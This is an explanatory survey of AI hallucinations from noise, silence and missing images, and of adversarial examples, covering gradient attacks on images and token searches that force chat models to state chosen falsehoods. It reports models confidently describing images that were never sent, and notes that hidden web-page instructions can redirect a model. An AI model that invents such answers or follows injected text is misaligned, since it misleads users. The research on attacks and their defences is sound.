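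A model given such a token may produce garbled text or an unrelated answer, because the token's vector carries almost no information about the string. These tokens are a clearer case of input outside the training distribution than obscure names are, and developers can find them in advance and filter them out. They can explain very few errors on ordinary questions, since hardly anyone types these strings except by accident or to provoke a failure.

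## Noise, silence and missing images

A glitch token carries almost no information, but the rest of the prompt usually does. In other cases the whole input is close to empty, as with an image of random pixels, a recording of a humming fan, or a question about a photograph that never arrived. Any specific answer then has to come from the model itself. (Nonsense prompts that researchers find by search are different, because the search selects them for their effect on the output.)

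### Features in random pixels

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) examined how an image encoder processes pure noise. The encoder was a small, 12-layer version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and does not write text. They made 1.3 million images by drawing every colour value independently from a bell curve. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the activations these images produced, using no photographs.

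To find out what the resulting features respond to, they ran 50,000 labelled photographs through CLIP. They then randomly chose some of the features and found the 16 photographs that activated each one most strongly. A feature passed the "purity" test if the labels of its 16 photographs had similar meanings, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Features in the early layers mostly responded to textures and repeating patterns, while some in the later layers responded to bookshelves, sharks or elephants.

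In the stricter steering test, Suresh and colleagues added a feature's direction to CLIP's activations for 32 photographs that did not normally activate that feature. The feature passed only if CLIP's top label changed to the feature's own label for all 32. They report that a very large share of the features passed the purity test and that a smaller number, mainly in the early and middle layers, also passed the steering test.

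So noise activates CLIP partly along directions that also matter for real objects. This does not show that CLIP detects an elephant in the noise. Both tests use photographs, and CLIP's responses to photographs are highly organised, so a random direction might also have 16 similar top photographs. Running the same tests on random directions would show how much the noise contributes.

The features also depended on the autoencoders' random starting values. Two sets with different starting values shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. Suresh and colleagues take the dip as a sign that the middle layers explore many interpretations of the noise. It could also mean that the features found there are less reliable.

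In a second set of experiments, they removed structure gradually by shuffling square tiles of photographs and the words in text given to Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters. This time they trained the autoencoders on normal photographs and text, and measured the average number of active features.

| Photographs, layer 6 | Active features | Text, layer 9 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
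| Intact | 966 | Intact | 68 |
| Tiles 112 pixels wide | 974 | Groups of 30 words | 71 |
| Tiles 56 pixels wide | 987 | Groups of 6 words | 91 |
| Tiles 28 pixels wide | 1,004 | Single words | 149 |

The finest shuffling added 81 features for text, more than doubling the count, and 38 for images, an increase of only 4%. These were the largest increases in any layer. In most other layers, the count for images changed by less than one feature.

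Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers impose more concepts on an input as its structure breaks down, but there are simpler explanations. This version of CLIP divides an image into squares 32 pixels wide, so shuffling tiles 28 pixels wide puts new edges inside those squares, and some of the additional features may respond to these edges. The autoencoder learned from ordinary activations, so it may also need more features to approximate an unusual one. The feature count would then measure how unusual the activations are, not how many concepts the model uses.

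### From features to errors in summaries

None of these experiments involved a false statement. To connect features with hallucinations, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B, a small chat model, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (unfaithful). The team recorded each feature's strongest response to each article and used linear regression to predict the summary's score from these values.

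On articles not used for fitting, features from layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.271$). They also correctly predicted whether a score was above or below the median 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18 did no better than chance.

An $R^2$ of 0.271 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, which is too weak to predict individual errors reliably. It is also only indirect evidence about noise, because the articles were normal. Some features may indicate that an article is long or covers football transfers, and Gemma may be bad at summarising such articles. A more direct test used the number of active features in layer 6 of CLIP to predict whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph. The predictions scored 0.65 for normal photographs and 0.61 for shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance.

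Suresh and colleagues then selected the ten features, out of 16,384, that mattered most to the regression and set them to zero while Gemma processed the articles. For the 252 summaries with the worst original scores, about a quarter of the total, the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one case, Gemma had invented a completion date for a review of older people's care in Wales, and the new summary left it out. In another, the new summary improved on the original by describing the article instead of giving a vague moral about staying positive, but this change did not remove an invented fact.

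Selecting the worst quarter makes the drop hard to interpret. A summary can score badly because the article is difficult or because of accidents of wording. A differently worded summary of the same article would tend to score closer to the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. Gemma used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the drop. But suppressing almost any ten features could change the wording, and that change alone could cause a drop.

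Suppose the average score for all articles was 0.45, and the scores of two differently worded summaries of the same article had a correlation of 0.6. A change with no real benefit would then be expected to bring the worst quarter to

$$0.45 + 0.6 \times (0.91 - 0.45) \approx 0.73$$

These numbers are made up, but they show that regression to the mean could explain nearly all of the drop. Suppressing ten random features would be a good control, as would measuring the change in score for the other three quarters. Even if suppression caused the whole drop, most of the problem would remain. The model also has only 2 billion parameters, and Suresh and colleagues leave open how their findings apply to the largest models.

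### Transcripts of silence

Speech recognition provides clearer evidence because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. The most studied system is OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Its encoder turns sound into vectors, and its decoder writes the transcript token by token. The decoder works much like the neural translator that produced medical prose from unfamiliar sentences, but with audio as the source instead of text.

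In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which collects recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these hallucinations, 38% were potentially harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority, which is about one in every 260 transcripts.

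Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes. Pauses may not be the only reason, since speakers who pause a lot may also be harder to understand. Recordings with no speech exclude unclear speech as a cause.

Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper on recordings without speech. The large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them, and the rate varied with the length of the clip. That figure includes applause markers and spelled-out animal noises, some of which may correctly describe the sound. Much of the output was stock material such as fillers, repeated acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles. This suggests that the decoder defaults to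 text that was common in its training data, similar to the default answers that Kang and colleagues found in question answering. Barański and colleagues compiled the most common hallucinations into a list for filtering transcripts.

Other systems have the same weakness. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, four of them produced text for 25% to 36% of a set of noise recordings. A system trained to account for uncertainty in the signal produced text for only 4.5%.

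Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a linear classifier can read information related to hallucination from the activations of Whisper's encoder, especially in the deeper layers. Steering those activations cut the hallucination rate of large-v3 on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, but slightly increased errors on real speech. The starting rate is more than twice the one Barański and colleagues found for the same version, so such rates depend heavily on the choice of recordings and settings.

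*Calm-Whisper* (2025) targeted particular attention heads in the decoder instead, and reduced hallucinations on non-speech audio by more than 80% without making speech recognition less accurate. Both results suggest that much of the information needed to recognize non-speech audio reaches the decoder, which writes a sentence anyway. The fault could spread to models trained on Whisper's transcripts, such as Distil-Whisper, but *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

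### Questions about images nobody sent

Detecting that an image is missing should be easier than detecting silence, because the input contains no image vectors. OpenAI tested whether its models notice missing images by removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the earlier reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

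Training probably explains much of this improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed important content, such as images, from some training requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not do the task. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training. The training closely resembled the test, so the 9% may not hold for other kinds of missing input.

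The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates of answering without the image for the reasoning versions of two later models:

| Rules for the form of the answer | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI found that some prompts required a strict format, such as only an integer, which left no room to point out that the image was missing, and GPT-5.2 put the format first. This can only be part of the explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Even so, the share of replies in ordinary use that OpenAI classed as deceptive, a broader category, fell from 7.7% to 1.6% over the same period.

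Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models from several companies. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In response to two other questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported 98 people in a crowd.

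An automatic judge counted every reply as a mirage unless the reply mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. The measure therefore includes confident replies that rely on general knowledge without describing an image.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most answered 90% to 100% of the questions as if they had an image. Consumer chat services detected the missing image more often than the same companies' developer APIs, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage.

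The invented images were also skewed toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind. Diseases, including urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in the replies than normal results. However, the researchers told the model that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which encouraged it to find something wrong. The results therefore do not show how often Gemini would invent a disease if an upload failed during an ordinary conversation.

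### How a question can supply its own answer

A question often reveals a lot about the image it refers to. Someone who asks what type of fracture an X-ray shows probably has an X-ray with a fracture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that a model fills in the missing image in this way. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ would then be an average over the possible images $v$:

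$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_v p(a \mid q, v)\,p(v \mid q)$$

Suppose that 80% of the chest X-rays people ask this question about show a broken rib and 20% show a broken collarbone. A model that can identify both from an image would give "rib" a probability of 0.8 if it received no image. Its answer of "rib" would be right for most patients but would not depend on their X-rays.

The paper argues that ordinary training does little to prevent this. The language part of the model has already been extensively pretrained. If the question alone predicts the answer well, the loss is low even when the model ignores the image, so training does little to make the model use it. The training data also contain no examples of how to respond when an image is missing. The proposal would also explain why Gemini's answers mention diseases, since people tend to collect and ask about images that show something unusual.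 But it assumes that models average over likely images, which the formula does not show.

Models can answer many benchmark questions without the images. The no-image percentages in the next table are calculated from counts that Asadi and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, no image | GPT-5.1, with image | Gemini 3 Pro, no image | Gemini 3 Pro, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
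| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 44.6% | 81.0% |

The MMMU-Pro results are striking because the benchmark's makers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Some of the other correct answers are luck, since random guessing among the five options in the first two benchmarks would get 20% right. By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from images on the first two benchmarks than it scored without them. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them. This contradicts the team's statement that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

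Images help more in some subjects than in others. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, they raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though a single model would do worse than the five combined.

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without showing it the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every image-reading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answer options were written, so its score doesn't measure medical skill. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the images.

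Telling a model that the image is missing can lower its accuracy. When the prompt stated this and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro and better in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in a different mode when it proceeds as if an image were present, and that it then uses patterns it does not use when openly guessing. The evidence comes from one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests that it had learned something about these datasets.

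Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks, but many of those may have been answered correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions. The filter also keeps questions whose wording misled all the models. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images, which is below chance for five options. This suggests that misleading wording still affected its answers when the image was present, which makes the cleaned score a poor estimate of how well the model interprets images.

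### Failing to perceive and failing to abstain

A model might invent an answer because it does not detect that the input is empty, or because it detects this and answers anyway. The evidence on missing images mostly supports the second explanation. A rule about answer format raised GPT-5.2's rate of invented answers from 54% to 88.8%, although the image was missing either way. Rewarding models for admitting that something is missing seems to reduce invented answers. Even so, a model may not explicitly represent the absence of an image unless training makes that useful. A direct test would be to ask models whether an image is attached, then check how often those that answer "no" still describe one when asked a question about it.

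When a model transcribes silence as speech, the cause can be a failure to abstain or a failure of perception. Whisper's encoder seems to carry a usable signal that no one is speaking, which suggests that the decoder needs to learn when to write nothing. But in a noisy recording with faint speech, it is hard to tell whether anyone spoke, and a system that stays silent too readily will drop words. The noise experiments on CLIP cannot separate the two failures because CLIP has no way to abstain. At most, they show that an encoder can represent noise partly in terms of familiar objects.

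Blank inputs are usually accidental, as when an upload fails or a speaker pauses. A more common risk is that a model receives an image but still answers from the question alone, or uses the image less as its attention to it fades during a long reply. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for such cases by comparing a model's replies to the same question with and without the image. This test is only approximate, because a model that examined the image properly may give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

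## What adversarial inputs are and why they work

An adversarial input comes from a deliberate search for something on which the model fails, whereas noise, silence and missing images usually reach a model by accident. For images, the search often finds a change too small for a person to see that makes the model give a wrong answer, and the model can give that answer with almost complete confidence.

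### The definition

Suppose that an input $x$ has the right answer $y$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes that leave $y$ right. An attacker looks for the change that makes the model's loss on the right answer as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

In practice, any change that produces a wrong answer is enough. A computer cannot directly check whether an altered photograph still shows a truck, so researchers instead limit the size of the change, for example by allowing no pixel value to change by more than $\varepsilon$. A standard search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. For text, the natural condition is that the meaning stays the same.

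An input is adversarial because of how someone arrived at it. The reply to it may or may not be a hallucination, depending on the reply's content, and ordinary inputs can also lead to hallucinations.

| Kind of input | Example | Faulty reply | Adversarial? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched-for change | A photograph of a truck with invisible alterations | "This is a car" | Yes | Yes |
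| Unfamiliar input | The capital of Australia, asked in Faroese | "Sydney" | No | Yes |
| Hard question | The birthday of an obscure botanist | An invented date | No | Yes |
| False premise | "Why did Canberra host the 1956 Olympics?" | A list of reasons | Only in a loose sense | Yes |
| Instruction to be wrong | "For a quiz, give me a false capital of Australia" | "Sydney" | No | No |

The false premise doesn't meet the strict definition of an adversarial input because it changes the right answer. Melbourne hosted the Games, so a model asked about Canberra should point out the mistake. A false premise, such as the fictitious blood test in a doctor's notes, is adversarial in a looser sense if somebody planted it to mislead the model.

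In the last row, the user asked for a falsehood and got one. But if the instruction comes from a third party, for example in hidden text on a web page that the model reads for the user, the user gets a false answer to an honest question. That answer meets the definition of a hallucination, although the model's mistake was to follow the third party's instruction.

Adversarial inputs are often unfamiliar too. The altered photo of the truck looks normal, but a camera would almost never produce that exact pattern of changes. Unlike most unfamiliar inputs, however, adversarial inputs are chosen because they cause errors. An attack's success rate reflects the worst of many candidate inputs, so it is a poor estimate of how often a typical unfamiliar input causes an error.

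### Ostriches, a panda and unrecognisable images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They turned the problem around by fixing a wrong label $l$ and looking for the smallest change $r$ that made a classifier $f$ choose it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

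The second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within its normal range. This method made AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches.

Random changes did much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make them hardly readable still left 51% of the classifications correct, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong left none correct. Some adversarial changes also worked on other networks. Changes built for a network with 200 units per layer made a network with 100 units per layer misclassify 20.3% of the images, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in it. Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit.

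The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). The classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value was changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their algorithm mutated images at random and kept those that raised AlexNet's confidence in one of 1,000 labels. When it mutated single pixels, the images looked like static and the median confidence was only 21.59%, though images for 45 labels reached 99% or more. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median was 88.11%. People would not recognise the objects in these patterns, but many contained a distinctive feature of the labelled object, such as the orange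 of a starfish against blue water.

That may be why people can partly predict such mistakes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested.

An unrecognisable image has no right label, so it is more like the noise images discussed earlier than like the panda. For some classifiers, finding such an image takes no search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it assigned a probability above 50% to some digit in 98.35% of cases.

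### Many tiny changes that add up

The pockets of adversarial inputs that Szegedy and colleagues described seemed to suggest that networks are highly irregular functions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The best strategy is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative one, so that all the effects point the same way. If $m$ is now the mean size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the score shifts by

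$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 0.007 and the mean weight is 0.01, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the logit for "panda" minus the logit for "gibbon" and starts at 4, a shift that lowers the score by this much reduces the probability of "panda" from 98% to about 0.15%.

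Random noise does little harm because the signs of its changes are random, so their effects on the same sum mostly cancel and the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$. With every weight at 0.01, that shift is about 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or 0.03.

A deep network isn't linear overall, but many networks consist largely of linear pieces, because such networks are easy to train. Near a given image, the gradient of the loss therefore plays the part of the weights:

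$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y)\bigr)$$

This recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1, a network built from linear pieces misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a network whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. When they moved an image steadily along the adversarial direction, the wrong answers continued over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets.

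*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the assumption of local linearity. It found that an image and its altered version lay on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network was significantly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This refutes the idea that a network is exactly linear around an image. It weakens the idea that small effects add up less, because the network's output can rise steadily even if its slope changes slightly many times along the way.

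The sum also depends on the assumed size of the weights, $m$. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the linear account predicts classifiers will be more vulnerable when their inputs have more dimensions. But if a sharper copy of a photograph has four times as many pixels, a classifier can reach the same score with weights a quarter as large, and $\varepsilon m n$ stays the same. High dimension makes a large shift possible, but whether it happens depends on what the classifier has learned.

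### Patterns that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the right label, and that training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

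$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\, f(x)\bigr] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile feature passes the first test but fails the second. In cats, the ears may be a robust feature, and some fine texture in the fur may be a fragile one.

To show that fragile features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all looked wrong. For each training picture, say of a dog, they chose a new label, say "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

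| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because learning from the visible content there would lead to wrong answers. If dogs are always labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise dogs by their shape will call every normal dog a cat. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied on the small changes, and what it learned from them must also apply to real cats.

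In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Gabriel Goh showed that, with random labels, robust features can leak into the changes and account for a little of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and that a new network cannot learn from, so fragile features do not explain every adversarial example.

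Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile features are. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only fragile features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained on real images by the same method. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, but those trained on fragile features reached as little as 31%. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They also found that training on the supposedly robust images gave little protection against stronger attacks or under other training methods.

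Their results narrow the claim but do not refute it. The features they extracted came from classifiers trained on labels, so it is unsurprising that these features suit classification best. A shortcut that works for classification is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

### Interference between crowded features

A third explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

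If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length one) and activity $a_i$, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector. The sum is interference from the other features. On a normal input few features are active, so it stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. For example, 200 features with an overlap of 0.1 and an activity of 0.05 each add 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the target feature, as much as if it were fully present.

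*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that the vulnerability of very small networks closely follows the number of features they pack into each dimension, but left open whether this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced both the crowding and the vulnerability.

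Gorton and Lewis could neither set nor directly measure the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also raised the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. This higher count may only mean that the activations are unusual, as with Suresh and colleagues' shuffled text.

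*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test. In its artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore calculate whether an altered input still had the same right answer. A linear network had to pass the evidence for $k$ classes through $m$ dimensions. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when $m = k$, but accuracy under attack fell steadily as they added classes while keeping $m$ fixed.

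The actual attacks closely matched the optimal attack that Stevinson and colleagues derived from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because in a linear network the gradient that guides the attack is built from those same overlaps. Their results on how attacks transfer between separately trained networks are more informative. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the input values were unrelated and the networks arranged their features differently, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

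Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would shift the scores of classes not involved in it (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so interference between classes is not the only cause. They say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

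Later work complicates the claim that robustness requires less crowding. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a network effectively uses. Adversarial training cut this number by up to 60% on ten-class problems but raised it by up to 100% on two-class problems, and wide networks tended to gain features. The estimates depend on the quality of the autoencoders used to make them, but a network that becomes more robust while using more features in the same space is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the theory.

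Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the second and third explanations. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones representing fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced crowding. The set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the attacks could change an input by 10% of its average length, or about 1 here, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2.

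According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise from random starting values even when each feature could have its own dimension, so they are not always a sign of crowding.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

In all three explanations, many small effects add up. All three also predict that adversarial inputs made for one network will often fool others, since separately trained networks may share similar weights, fragile features or internal arrangements. The relabelling experiment does not distinguish between the explanations either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, and a new network could learn from those too.

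The explanations differ on whether the vulnerability would be removed by making units less linear, changing the training data, or giving each feature more room. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, a linear network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, so linearity alone is not sufficient to cause them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and an attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That classifier computes a single score and has no hidden layer in which features could crowd together, so superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples.

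The fragile-features explanation fits both cases. In the artificial task, every input value helps define the right answer, so an attacker has no features to exploit that are merely correlated with it. With the digits, many pixels are correlated with being a 3 without making the shape a 3. Linearity explains how an attacker can exploit many of these weak correlations at once, and crowding can add more of them. This combined explanation is plausible, but two toy cases do not establish it for large networks.

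The most useful missing experiment would vary the amount of superposition in a large network, keep the data the same and measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no method for this, and Bereska and colleagues list it as future work. Other explanations remain open. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the set of images a network accepts as, say, a cat varies in far more dimensions than the set a person would accept, so every image lies close to every class. It finds this mismatch even in highly robust networks, which are still much easier to fool than human vision.

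### From pixels to words

The pixel argument applies directly to a vision-language model, because its image encoder takes thousands of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly. Text has no equivalent of a change of 0.007. A gradient may indicate that a token's vector should move a little in some direction, but there is usually no token at that point, so the attacker has to swap in a different token and test the effect.

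Attackers have an advantage in text because they have so many possible changes to choose from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ ways to replace five tokens of a prompt, though nearly all of them change its meaning. There are $10^{100}$ ways to append 20 tokens to a question, and most of them leave its meaning unchanged. The added tokens may look like gibberish, so a change can be very noticeable even if it preserves the meaning.

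Checking that a reworded question still means the same thing is also harder than measuring how much an image's pixels have changed. "Which city is Australia's capital?" clearly has the same answer as "What is the capital of Australia?" But replacing "Which drugs treat this infection?" with "Which drugs cure this infection?" may change the right answer, so a model that responds differently has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers therefore need people or another model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same, and errors in those judgements can make a model look more vulnerable than it is.

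The fragile-feature account has a close counterpart in text. Associations such as the one between *The Lion King* and Elton John help a model predict its training corpus but mislead it on some prompts. However, the image results may not carry over to text, because Li and colleagues found fragile image features least useful under methods that, like text pretraining, need no human labels.

Crowding occurs in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from a vector with 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts damages old ones about similar names, which also suggests interference, but during learning. None of the experiments on superposition and attacks described here tested whether interference makes a language model state something false.

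Adversarial inputs are also more likely to arise without an attacker in text than in images. A user may well type a paraphrase that happens to change the model's answer, whereas a photographer will almost never produce the altered panda by chance. Errors on natural paraphrases are therefore more relevant to ordinary hallucinations than errors on strings that only a search would find.

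## Experiments that provoke hallucinations with altered prompts and images

When researchers search for prompts and images that make generative models state falsehoods, they usually find some. The relevance of a successful search to ordinary errors depends on how freely the researchers could change the input, how many attempts they made, and what they counted as a hallucination.

### Falsehoods chosen in advance

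In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) made two older chat models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat, produce falsehoods written beforehand. To write these, the researchers collected common-knowledge questions and correct answers, then changed the subject, verb or object of each answer to make it false. One of the false answers was that Barry Diller founded Apple.

Their search adapts the gradient attacks on images to text. For each position in the prompt, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the target sentence. It then tries a random selection of single-token swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. One version starts from the real question and may replace only a few tokens, while the other starts from random tokens. The table shows how often each version produced the chosen falsehood.

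| Starting prompt | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Real question | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Random tokens | 80.77% | 30.77% |

All four rates are multiples of 1/26, so the test set probably contained only 26 questions, and 30.77% would mean eight successes. Lengthening the random prompts from 20 tokens to 30 gave the search more tokens to adjust and raised the success rate on LLaMA2 from 30.77% to 65.38%.

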